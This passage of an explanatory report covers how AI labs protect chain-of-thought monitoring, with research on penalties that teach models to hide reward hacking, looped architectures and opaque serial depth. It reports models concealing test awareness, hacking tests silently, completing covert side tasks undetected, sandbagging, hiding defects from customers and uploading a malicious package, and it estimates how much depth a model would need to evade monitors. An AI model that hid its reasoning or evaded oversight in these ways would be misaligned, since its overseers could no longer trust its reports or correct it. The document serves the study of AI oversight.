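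These estimates come from people who have not seen Anthropic's systems, and the later discoveries suggest the job was bigger than they thought, since Anthropic was still finding new sources of leakage months after it knew to look for them. But Redwood's basic point still holds. The error affected several models, and a crude check would very probably have caught it in Mythos Preview.

Redwood did not regard the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work. It praised the company for reporting them, and thought Anthropic took more care with the measures its safety case mainly depended on. It worried about later models, when mistakes will be more serious and AI systems will do much of the work of building training environments. It also congratulated OpenAI on apparently keeping its own CoTs away from graders, although OpenAI turned out to have had accidents too.

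### What Anthropic relies on instead

Anthropic's defence, in effect, is that it never relied heavily on CoT monitoring. The April assessment of Mythos Preview rests on several other kinds of evidence. Anthropic checks its training environments for ways to cheat, watches what models do during training, tests their behaviour before release and monitors how its own staff use them. It also trains Claude to follow a constitution, a document describing the values Anthropic wants it to have.

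For its behavioural tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions in which another AI model acted as an investigator. The investigator could write Mythos 5.1's instructions, play the user, supply tools, and go back and retry a conversation differently. A judge model then scored the results on several dozen kinds of behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that the tests cover very long tasks and models working together only thinly.

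According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's interpretability tools indicated that in about 29 per cent of transcripts from behavioural testing, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but did not mention this in its reasoning. This supports Anthropic's doubts that the CoT is a complete record. It also makes the test results harder to trust, since a model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested.

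Anthropic tries to protect all these methods from its own training. It compares its audits and monitors to the held-out test data that researchers use to check whether a model has really learned something. When an audit finds a fault, researchers build a separate, simpler test that reproduces it, use that test to develop a fix, and then train the model on a third set of examples. They do not train on the original audit or keep adjusting the fix until the audit passes. Anthropic chose this training method for the sake of oversight, and it is broader than OpenAI's rule because it covers many oversight methods, not only the CoT. Anthropic has also researched network designs that would be easier to interpret, but these safeguards are for models whose internal workings remain hard to read.

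Redwood Research summarizes the resulting argument as saying that Anthropic's assessment would probably have found out if Mythos Preview had been consistently pursuing bad goals. The argument depends on the CoT more than Anthropic's modest statements about monitoring suggest. One of its main premises is that models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and part of the evidence is that they struggle to keep secrets out of their reasoning. The monitor in Anthropic's tests of covert behaviour also reads the reasoning. If the leaks taught models to leave things out of their reasoning, they weakened some of the evidence that was supposed to make CoT monitoring less important.

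Anthropic also examines the CoT when something goes wrong. During a cybersecurity evaluation, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Anthropic noted that the model had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic attributed the incident partly to the model's tendency to ignore or misread such evidence. That explanation is easier to accept if the model had no incentive to write innocent reasons for its actions.

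The one claim about the CoT that Anthropic makes with some confidence is that a model cannot reason at much length about a subject it leaves out, because a transformer is limited in how many serial steps it can take. When Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well, so it was probably not hiding a code in the wording. Meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" in place of reasoning helped the model a little, but Anthropic thinks filler allows only work that the network can do in parallel. Redwood Research likewise thinks that training on the CoT mostly changes what a model tends to write down rather than what it has to.

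The leaks may therefore have left the stronger of the two arguments for CoT monitoring intact, but that argument is weakening for other reasons. In LinuxArena, another test of covert side tasks, Anthropic turned off Mythos 5.1's extended thinking and limited it to one short sentence per turn. It still completed the side task in about half of its attempts. With thinking off and the most effective instructions, it completed the task undetected about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when it could think at length. The model apparently does not need to write much to complete tasks like these.

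Anthropic took a different view from OpenAI of CoT monitoring. It was already saying in February 2025, before the accidents, that CoT monitoring could not support a strong safety argument, so this was not an excuse it came up with later. But that view does not explain the accidents. Anthropic considered its rule important enough to publish, yet did not do the fairly easy checks that would have shown it was breaking the rule. This suggests that following the rule was also a lower priority.

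### The five questions

Anthropic had already tried grading the CoT, so leaving it ungraded was a choice. Some of its earlier models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning, and Opus 4's CoTs were open to oversight during training.

Anthropic's reasons for not applying character training to Claude's chain of thought (CoT) changed over time. In 2025, it first said that this would help Claude reach the right answer. It did not fully explain until 2026, after the practice had begun, its argument that training on the CoT would spoil it as a measure of alignment. Anthropic's policy is therefore weaker evidence than OpenAI's statement, made the day it released o1-preview, of a deliberate choice to make models easier to align.

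There is little sign that Anthropic gave up much to follow the rule. On the public record, it did more to correct a different mistake. While training the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic found that a faulty dataset was teaching the model to misbehave. It fixed the fault and found that the behaviour had largely gone away, but still restarted training from a point before it had introduced the dataset. Mowshowitz's account mentions no such restart for the leaked CoTs, and Anthropic released the same model with at least 2.7 per cent of its episodes affected. Anthropic may have found some of those leaks too late to restart.

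Anthropic has kept the rule as policy but has followed it much less consistently. In August 2026, while competing hard with OpenAI, it still listed exposure of the CoT as a failure of its safety process and was working on new controls.

An outsider could not have discovered any of the leaks. Anthropic's users never see the reward code, and everything public about the leaks comes from the company's own disclosures, some of them redacted. Asking Anthropic's staff would not have helped either, because for several consecutive models they could have said in good faith, but wrongly, that they did not train on the CoT.

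## Google DeepMind's rules for when reasoning may be optimised

OpenAI and Anthropic adopted a general rule against training on the chain of thought (CoT). Researchers at Google DeepMind think that only some rewards on the CoT damage it, and that a developer can often predict which ones before training starts.

Rohin Shah leads the company's AGI safety team. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) recall that a couple of years earlier most people told them the CoT was unfaithful and therefore useless, which they thought was true mainly of easy tasks. They credit their team with helping to persuade the field that the CoT was worth preserving, though they are judging their own team's work. Google DeepMind staff also signed the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. That advice allows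 some training on the CoT if a developer can tell which kinds are safe.

### Rewards that conflict with readable reasoning

In March 2026 Google DeepMind researchers published a framework for making that prediction. It assumes that current models start out with a strong tendency to write down what they are doing, and it divides the reward in training into two parts:

total reward = output reward + CoT reward

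The output reward depends only on the final result, such as whether a program passes its tests. The CoT reward depends only on the text of the reasoning. The two conflict if the model cannot earn a high CoT reward while describing the work that earns a high output reward. This happened when Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised plans to cheat. Cheating still earned the output reward, but an honest description of it lost the CoT reward.

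The two rewards are independent if some text can satisfy both. For example, a model required to reason in capital letters can still say, in capitals, that it is about to hack the tests. The rewards agree if writing text that earns the CoT reward also improves the model's work, as when a grader marks down faulty steps in a proof. Grading steps this way is a form of process supervision, so the framework would allow some training that a flat ban rules out.

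The researchers' coin-flip task shows how a seemingly harmless reward can cause a conflict. The model has to work out which side a coin shows after a sequence of flips, so it keeps a running record in its CoT. A monitor checks whether the text reveals that the model is reasoning about a coin. The researchers then penalise long CoTs. The model still needs its record to get the answer right, but phrases like "the coin now shows tails" are now too long. It might write "T" instead, and under a stronger penalty it might use one mark for several flips. In the experiment, the abbreviations became so terse that a reader could not be sure what the model was reasoning about, although nobody had penalised it for mentioning coins.

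Length penalties save money, so a lab might use them and cause this kind of damage even while it bans its graders from judging the content of the CoT.

The researchers tried several pairs of rewards on the coin task and on a coding task in which the model plants a backdoor, a hidden weakness that an attacker could use. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they were independent or in agreement. Conflicting rewards were also much harder for models to satisfy. This may explain why some earlier experiments applied optimisation pressure to the CoT and found no loss of monitorability.

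These tasks were simple and the researchers knew exactly what each one required, which a company training a commercial model often doesn't. A penalty for talking about cheating doesn't conflict with the reward for a coding task that has no loopholes, but if the task has a loophole that nobody has noticed, the same penalty can teach the model to exploit it without saying so in its CoT. To apply the framework safely, a lab would need to know where the loopholes in its tasks are, and finding them is one of the main reasons to read the CoT. A flat ban on optimising the CoT is cruder, but it doesn't require that knowledge.

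### Legibility and coverage

Labs can also measure whether the CoT stays monitorable as they change their models. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes two scores, each from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether the user could read and follow the reasoning. Coverage measures whether the CoT contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same output. A complete proof in a language the user cannot read would score 0 for legibility but could score 4 for coverage.

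Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, scores the CoT only on hard problems that the tested model has solved correctly. On an easy problem, the model may have made up the CoT after reaching the answer, and on a failed one, the CoT may be muddled simply because its reasoning was confused. Wrong turns and wordiness do not lower the score as long as the CoT contains the necessary reasoning and a person can follow it.

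Emmons and colleagues tested the scorer on good chains of thought that they had deliberately damaged. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language cut the legibility score to half the maximum or less. Removing important steps lowered the coverage score, but the remaining text often stayed perfectly legible.

They then tested five models on difficult science, maths and reasoning problems. Average legibility ranged from 97.3 per cent of the maximum for Qwen3 235B, a Chinese open-weight model, to 99.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Coverage ranged from 95.3 per cent for Qwen3 to 99.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers considered most of the differences negligible. Because Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the scorer and one of the models tested, they repeated the scoring with Gemini 2.5 Flash and got similar results. This is a fairly weak check because the two models are closely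 related.

Scores this high are more useful as a baseline than as proof of safety. If a new version of a model dropped to 80 per cent, its developers would know something had gone wrong. But a model that scores 99 per cent might still not write down a plan it wanted to hide, and Emmons and colleagues say their method cannot replace tests against a model that is trying to evade its monitor.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that a later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is better than any other current model at controlling what it writes in its CoT, and that Gemini models generally have more of this control than OpenAI's. Nobody knew this about Gemini 3.1 Pro when Google released it, because the benchmark for this ability did not exist yet. OpenAI treats such control as an imperfect sign that a model will be hard to monitor, and has found that reinforcement learning and training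 on model-written data can increase this control. This gives some reason for concern, because a model could write very clear CoTs by default and still be good at concealing things in them.

### The accidental penalty on Gemini's reasoning

In October 2026 Google disclosed that it had accidentally done something like OpenAI's experiment when a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to a model's written reasoning during training. The run was small and did not contribute to any released Google model. The details come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng quotes. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the case to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

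During training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the CoT, but features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Someone who tracked only the terms in the CoT would therefore have thought the penalty was working.

Suppose the model committed 100 hacks early in training, and the number of hacks grew at the same rate as the signs of them, reaching 126 late in training. Silent hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while the hacks it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. On these figures, the model still mentioned most of its hacks but used far fewer of the telltale words. A monitor that interpreted the meaning of the text would still have had evidence to find in nearly two thirds of the cases, though a keyword search would probably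 have done much worse.

Google also looked at a comparable run after it had stopped the grader from seeing the reasoning. In that run, the model talked about hacking about as often at the end of training as at the beginning. This makes it likely that the drop in the first run was caused by the penalty, and not by the model learning its tricks so well that it no longer needed to discuss them.

Google analysed existing runs, which may have differed in ways other than the penalty, and a single small run gives little idea of how large the effect would be in a full-sized model. The evidence also cannot establish that the penalty caused the extra hacking, since cheating often increases during reinforcement learning anyway, as it did in the unpenalised version of OpenAI's model. The case is useful mainly because it came from an ordinary engineering mistake, whereas OpenAI had set out to produce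 the effect.

Google's own scores for legibility and coverage would probably not have detected the problem, because they cover only tasks that the model has solved correctly. A model that hacks gets the reward without solving the task.

### Training the chain of thought to be monitorable

In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026), Bakker and Anwar draw nearly the opposite lesson from the fragility of the CoT. They argue that developers should add a training stage to make the CoT a better guide to what the model does next, because ordinary training can make it less informative even when it is protected from graders.

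In their method, the model makes several attempts at each prompt x. Each attempt i consists of a chain of thought zᵢ and an output oᵢ, and earns the reward

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

Here n is the number of attempts and |oᵢ| is the length of the output. The first term in the brackets measures how likely the output is after its own CoT, and the second measures how likely it is on average across all the CoTs in the group. Suppose there are four attempts, and one output has a probability of 0.8 after its own CoT but 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the part in brackets is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the output were equally likely after every CoT, the reward would be zero, because the CoT would add no information about the output beyond what the prompt already gave.

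Bakker and Anwar concentrate the training on the least informative CoTs, so that the model gains little by improving those that are already clear. They also penalise the model for changing the outputs it tends to give after a particular CoT, because it could otherwise raise its reward by inventing a private code that people cannot understand. They do not use a monitor in training, so the model does not learn to fool a particular one.

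They tried the method on models whose CoTs they had deliberately degraded. They first used a length penalty to shorten the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. On a set of hard science questions, this lowered the combined score for legibility and coverage from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The extra training recovered 56 per cent of that drop and kept 80 per cent of the reduction in tokens. On maths problems, it recovered only 24 per cent of the drop.

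In another experiment, they started with a small coding model that had learned to pass the visible tests by cheating while hiding this from a monitor:

| | Before | Extra training without the penalty on private codes | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that cheated | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Correct solutions | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Cheats the monitor caught | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
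| Other solutions wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

The full method produced far more correct code and few false alarms, but the monitor still missed more than 60 per cent of the remaining cheats. It worked better on a customer-service model that had learned to deny product defects and obscure its reasons. Denials fell from 55.6 to 24.5 per cent of relevant cases, and the share of them that the monitor caught rose from 39.5 to 93.1 per cent. Bakker and Anwar also tested models whose CoTs they had not degraded, and found that monitors became better at predicting unsafe answers on three safety benchmarks.

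Bakker and Anwar acknowledge that they do not know whether the method works on problems that arise naturally in stronger models, or whether its benefits survive further training. They cannot rule out that a model will learn to write informative CoTs while keeping the ability to hide its reasoning when it matters. They also note that the CoTs roughly doubled in length in one test on ethical dilemmas, which would be expensive in a commercial product.

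A CoT could also earn the reward by simply drafting the final answer, which would predict that answer very well without explaining why the model chose it. OpenAI and Anthropic's general objection to training on the CoT also applies, since a good monitorability score would be less reassuring after training meant to produce one.

Google's framework is more favourable to the proposal. An honest account of the model's work can also be informative, so this reward need not conflict with the output reward. If a developer is going to put any pressure on the CoT, this is probably one of the safer kinds. But Bakker and Anwar's results are too limited to justify using it on a model whose CoT is still in good condition.

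### What Google would do without a readable chain of thought

Shah and Farquhar say that if Google DeepMind loses the ability to monitor the CoT, it will probably rely next on AI control, which means measures intended to prevent serious harm even if a model is working against its developers, such as monitoring its actions and blocking dangerous ones. The company has published a roadmap for this work and is building monitors into the agents its own staff use. It has also worked with the British government's AI Security Institute to study the practical difficulties.

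Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers are preparing for models that reason without readable text, and the company has proposed measuring the opaque serial depth of new architectures. It has already studied how transparent DiffusionGemma is, a model that generates text by diffusion instead of the usual token-by-token process.

Shah and Farquhar list better control monitors among the benefits of a readable CoT, so if Google lost the CoT early, it would have to fall back on control before it had used the CoT to make control as good as possible. Shah and Farquhar describe their research as helping companies keep reasoning transparent "for longer than would have happened by default", so they do not seem to assume that it will last.

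### The five questions

Google could have penalised reasoning during training, and had already done so with one model by accident. It says it left the reasoning unpenalised for safety reasons.

The timing is harder to establish. Google DeepMind staff signed a position paper in July 2025 that supported preserving the chain of thought, but it did not announce how the company trains its models. Google stated its practice plainly in October 2026, two years after OpenAI did. By then the idea had wide support among researchers, so the statement is weaker evidence that Google chose the practice independently.

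There is no clear sign that Google gave up much for it. It would be better evidence if Google accepted longer and more expensive reasoning in Gemini to avoid the kind of length penalty that caused the problem in the coin-flip task. Its researchers have warned about such penalties, but that does not establish that Gemini's training avoids them.

It is also too early to say whether the practice will last under competition. Shah personally opposes firm safety commitments because research keeps changing what seems wise. For example, some researchers used to favour adding more writing about AI alignment to the training data, and many now want to filter it out. Shah also thinks Google is unusually careful to say only what it expects to keep doing. Both views are more consistent with a conditional rule than with a permanent promise.

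Emmons and colleagues published their complete scoring prompt, so anyone can use it on a model whose raw CoT they can read. They could score Gemini because they worked at Google and had access to its internal reasoning. Google's practice is harder for outsiders to check because ordinary users see a summary of that reasoning.

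## GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's limit on looped computation

Keeping graders away from the chain of thought (CoT) helps with oversight only if the model needs to write down its reasoning, and much of that need comes from its architecture. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly runs some of its layers more than once before it writes each token. This looping lets the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Press reports also said that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the CoT legible. If the reports are right, OpenAI adopted an architecture that makes a model harder to oversee, but limited its use to reduce that problem.

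### How a looped transformer works

In an ordinary transformer, the list of internal numbers for each token goes through the stack of layers once. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, sends the list through some of the layers several times. A common design works like this:

1. A few opening layers process the list once.
2. A middle block of layers processes it, and the result goes back to the start of the same block. This happens a number of times, with the same weights each time.
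3. A few closing layers process the list once and produce a probability for every possible next token.

After the last loop, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model writes nothing between loops, so whatever it works out there stays in its internal numbers. Looping is a limited form of latent reasoning, which is reasoning that a network does without writing it as text, because the model can still write a chain of thought as it produces tokens.

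Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, traces the idea to the Universal Transformer of 2018, which repeated a single layer. The number of loops could vary from token to token. After each loop, a small trained function computed a probability of stopping, and the looping ended once the sum of these probabilities passed a set threshold. In other designs, the developer fixes the number of loops, or whoever runs the model chooses it.

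Recurrent neural networks, an older type of language model, also reuse their layers, but from one token to the next. They carry forward a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far, so the chain of unreadable computation grows with the text. In a looped transformer, the chain ends when the loops for each token end.

Some researchers are trying to restore the longer chain. The full-bandwidth transformer of August 2026 mixes the final internal numbers for one token into the input for the next. Raschka reports that in a small model this shortened the written reasoning on maths problems without reducing accuracy, but this effect disappeared after the model was trained to follow instructions. Critics call the extreme form of such designs "neuralese", because the model would do most of its thinking in a language of its own.

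### Counting the unreadable steps

One way to compare these designs is by opaque serial depth, the measure that Google DeepMind researchers proposed. If a model's computation is drawn as a diagram of simple operations, each taking its inputs from earlier ones, opaque serial depth is the number of steps on the longest path that doesn't pass through readable text.

Redwood Research has since worked out in detail what should count as readable. Output counts only if the model learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as prose, code or images. New symbols without a human meaning don't count, nor do ordinary words that the model was trained to use as a code for its internal numbers. Reinforcement learning that happens to garble the CoT does not change the depth, because the depth measures how much a model could work out unseen, not how clearly it writes. A developer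 can calculate it before training starts, when it can still choose a different design.

An invented example shows what looping does to the count. Suppose a model has 8 opening layers, a middle block of 16 layers that runs three times, and 8 closing layers. Each token goes through

8 + (16 × 3) + 8 = 64

layers, although the model stores the weights of only 32. The table sets it beside two other invented models that also store 32 layers. Each model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

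| Design | Layers each token goes through | Longest unreadable chain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 32 | 32 layers |
| Middle 16 layers looped three times | 64 | 64 layers |
| Final internal numbers carried from token to token | 32 | 32,000 layers |

In the ordinary and looped models, writing more tokens does not lengthen the chain, because each written token restarts the count. The last model can pass results back to its lower layers without writing them out, so its chain grows with every token.

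Each layer also contains many steps. For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives the approximate formula

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token internally, n is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The formula uses logarithms because a computer can add many numbers in pairs, so eight numbers take three rounds of addition and sixteen take four. With d = 8,192 and n = 131,072, each layer takes 86 steps. The ordinary model in the example would then have a depth of 2,752, and the looped one 5,504. By Redwood's count, no open-source model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

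### Why a lab would want loops

Looping mainly saves the memory used to store a model's weights. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026, runs all 22 of its layers twice, so each token goes through 44 layers but the model stores weights for only 22. It needs about as much computation as an ordinary 44-layer model. It also needs about as much memory for attention, because each pass keeps its own record of the earlier tokens. Nanbeige's developers tried using one record for both passes, which halved that memory but made the model worse.

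The extra steps seem to help with reasoning more than with knowledge. In experiments from 2025 that Raschka describes, reusing layers barely changed how much information a model could memorise, but it improved results on multi-step maths problems. The theory of serial depth predicts this, because an ordinary model has to write down intermediate steps to solve such problems.

Astra's design reportedly resembles a 2025 model built by Geiping and colleagues. That model has 3.5 billion parameters, with two opening layers, a repeated block of four, and two closing layers. The researchers varied the number of loops at random during training so that whoever ran the finished model could choose 8, 32 or 64. At 64 loops, a token goes through 260 layers. Results on a test of everyday common sense mostly stopped improving after about eight loops, but results on school maths problems and programming tasks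 improved with more.

Other developers have chosen fewer loops. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking runs its 48 layers four times. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two loops because a third improved performance only slightly and made training slower and less stable. *SMELT*, a September 2026 study, compared ordinary models with models that ran the middle half of their layers twice, with roughly equal computation per token, parameter counts and attention memory. It estimated that the looped models needed 6.8 to 18 per cent less training computation to predict text equally well.

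That is a useful saving on a very expensive training run, but it is much smaller than some press figures. Kahn's Fortune article, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (2026), gives savings of 50 to 90 per cent without naming a study. The benefit may also depend on model size. In one 2025 comparison, ordinary transformers did best at the smallest scale, and a flexible looped design caught up only in larger models. All the published models are far smaller than Astra is likely to be, so their results are an uncertain guide to what OpenAI gained.

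### The September reports and OpenAI's reply

About two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* publicly revealed the model's looping. An essay published the next day, *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, says the article compared Astra's design to the one by Geiping and colleagues and mentioned that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

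The first people to comment were alarmed. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the move "potentially reckless". In July several OpenAI models had attacked the company Hugging Face on their own, and Wildeford pointed out that investigators had relied heavily on the models' CoTs to work out what happened. According to Kahn, several critics were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

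OpenAI researchers had warned about this kind of change. In the November 2025 talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak of OpenAI listed a shift towards latent reasoning as one of four threats to CoT monitoring. Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper on monitorability by Korbak and colleagues.

Pachocki replied within hours that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He wrote that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that CoT monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but for reasons other than changes in architecture.

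This reply neither confirms nor denies the looping. Kahn writes that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looped transformers, but Pachocki's post mentions only depth. Raschka notes that the depth figure would also fit a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4, though he thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes a guess that Astra loops three or four times.

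Pachocki's figure is reassuring about the worst case, because a model that reasoned almost entirely in its internal numbers would be far more than twice as deep as GPT-4. But the range is still wide. If GPT-4 had a depth of 100 units, Astra's could be anywhere from 50 to 200. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Astra replaced, would be more useful. Pachocki's statement would still be true if Sol was half as deep as GPT-4 and Astra twice as deep as GPT-4, which would be a fourfold increase from Sol to Astra. An increase that large is unlikely, but OpenAI has published nothing that rules it out.

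### How far monitorability fell

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra, describes the model as better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the details.

OpenAI repeated the evaluations from its December 2025 study of monitorability, with a few additions. Astra performed a task, and Sol, acting as the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. When the monitor could read only the CoT, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Astra tended to write less, and its CoT was more often empty or nearly empty. The gap was especially large at medium reasoning effort, because Astra's CoTs were much shorter than Sol's at that setting.

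Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote at greater length, but some remained. In one test, the researchers added a patient's opinion to a health question. This shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its CoT appeared unrelated to the opinion. In a coding test, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as a normal way of organising the program, while Sol more often stated explicitly that it was getting round the rule. OpenAI did not think this was necessarily deliberate.

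Monitors that saw only Astra's actions and final answers did better than they had with Sol. In a few tests the improvement was real, because Astra's answers disclosed more about what had influenced them. But monitors that saw everything, as OpenAI's do in practice, generally did worse than they had with Sol.

OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute also measured two abilities that could make monitoring harder:

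| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its CoT, in CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed instructions about its CoT (AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon in maths without a CoT (AI Security Institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The instructions about the CoT were harmless, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. The time horizon measures how hard a problem the model can solve without writing out its reasoning. A horizon of 30.9 minutes means that Astra correctly answered about half of the competition problems that would take a person about that long.

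The institute warned that its time horizon estimate might be too high because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training. It also had little time for its tests, and it did not test whether Astra actually escapes monitoring. But *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, an outside analysis, gives a similar estimate, probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. Even 8 minutes is more than twice the institute's figure for Sol.

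Astra's chain of thought was still mostly understandable. The institute found that it was more compressed than Sol's and had more unclear phrases. The institute also saw early signs that it became less legible in the later turns of long tasks.

OpenAI also instructed Astra to misbehave without being noticed, and it sometimes succeeded even against the company's own monitors. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra secretly trying to do badly on a test. But the researchers found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning in text about something else. When they told it to secretly solve an unrelated maths problem that was hard enough to require written working, a monitor that saw everything always detected it. The basic argument for CoT monitoring therefore still holds for hard tasks, but it applies to fewer tasks than it did with Sol.

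These tests show what Astra can do when told to. In OpenAI's other tests, it was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety limits. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) says models may be getting safer while becoming harder to monitor. But a developer has less reason to trust good results from a model that can hide its reasoning.

### Whether looping caused the fall

OpenAI says that architecture did not cause the decline. In the system card, it said it was "quite confident" that changes of architecture did not explain Astra's greater control over its CoT, and "fairly confident" that no significant grading of the CoT had taken place. In his essay three days after the release, Pachocki gave a third reason for the decline, in addition to supervised conversations and better pretraining. He wrote that models are also getting better at thinking about and manipulating their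 own reasoning.

Some evidence supports this. Astra's control over its chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning, more than it had in earlier models. A network normally keeps the same architecture throughout such training, so the growth must have come at least partly from the training.

Pachocki in his post and Korbak in a statement went further and denied that architecture explained the overall decline. However, the confidence OpenAI expressed in the system card covers only Astra's control over its CoT, not its shorter CoTs or its greater ability to work without one, which extra depth would affect most directly. OpenAI also found that control over the CoT was correlated with the ability to work without one, so looping could have contributed to both.

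Raschka gives a different reason to doubt that looping is to blame. Better models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they write less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses 80 per cent more tokens to reach similar performance, and Raschka does not believe anyone is seriously worried that Sol is much less interpretable than Luna. The comparison shows that CoTs can get shorter without loops, but it is less reassuring than he suggests. OpenAI's December 2025 study found that a small model that reasons for longer is easier to monitor than a larger one of similar ability.

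Redwood Research considers the cause unclear, but says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly. The jump in maths without a CoT is the best reason to take this seriously. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, research on open-weight models suggests that the time horizon doubles when the number of layers rises by a factor of 1.3. Going from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes takes about three doublings, and

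1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2

so a model a little over twice as deep as Sol could account for the whole jump. This is a very rough calculation. The essay's author warns that the factor of 1.3 comes from experiments with several confounding influences, and expects extra loops to help less than extra layers. Better training surely helped Astra too. Still, the calculation suggests that a change within Pachocki's factor of two could matter a great deal.

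The most likely explanation is that training and general ability caused much of the decline and that any extra depth made it worse. OpenAI could measure how much the depth contributed, for example by training a similar model without loops and running the same tests on it.

### How much depth is too much

Even if looping did little harm in Astra, it could matter more in later models. Those who are less worried argue that whether depth comes from loops or extra layers shouldn't affect monitoring. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites the argument that a model with 32 layers run twice should be no harder to monitor than one with 64 layers run once. The essay suggests that the looped model might even be slightly easier to monitor, because repeating the same weights restricts what the network can compute.

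Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research accepts that low depth is better but worries about how easily it could rise. He wrote that Pachocki's statement was consistent with Astra having a "dial" that is set low for now. He wanted to know whether OpenAI could run Astra at a much greater depth, perhaps after a little extra training, and whether the new design would make it natural to increase the depth a lot in the next model.

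Loops are easier to add than layers. A deeper ordinary model is slower and more expensive to train, and the developer cannot add depth to it by changing a setting. With a looped model, a lab could do most of the training with few loops and then raise the number. Geiping and colleagues built their model to allow this, but Nanbeige's developers found little benefit beyond two loops. Nobody outside the leading labs knows which result would hold for a model of Astra's size. If more loops do help, a company that is losing customers could give up readable reasoning much faster than it could train a new model.

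Geoffrey Irving of Britain's AI Security Institute disputes that a limit on depth makes a model safe. He asked experts in circuit complexity, the study of what circuits of a given size and depth can compute. He wrote that their answer so far is that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low. He called a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound".

Irving could be right because the proofs that a transformer needs a CoT concern problems that keep getting longer. They do not establish that a network will fail on any particular problem of ordinary length, such as deciding whether to leave a damaging remark out of the CoT, which might take very few steps.

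Fabien Roger of Anthropic proposed a much higher limit. On his definition, a model still reasons mainly in text if it performs no more than 100,000 operations in sequence without passing through words. He estimated that one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400, so a model of that depth could loop 250 times and still count as reasoning in text. Roger's unit differs from Redwood's, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. Irving considers a definition like this a poor guide to safety, and Astra's loss of monitorability supports his view, since it happened at a depth far below Roger's limit.

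*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a rough estimate that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to become twice as good at evading monitors in SHADE-Arena, the test of covert side tasks that Anthropic also uses. The essay also says that twice the depth of GPT-4 is probably not enough for a robust plan to deceive investigators, but that ten or twenty times might be. These estimates suggest that Astra's depth is still somewhat below what a model would need to escape oversight.

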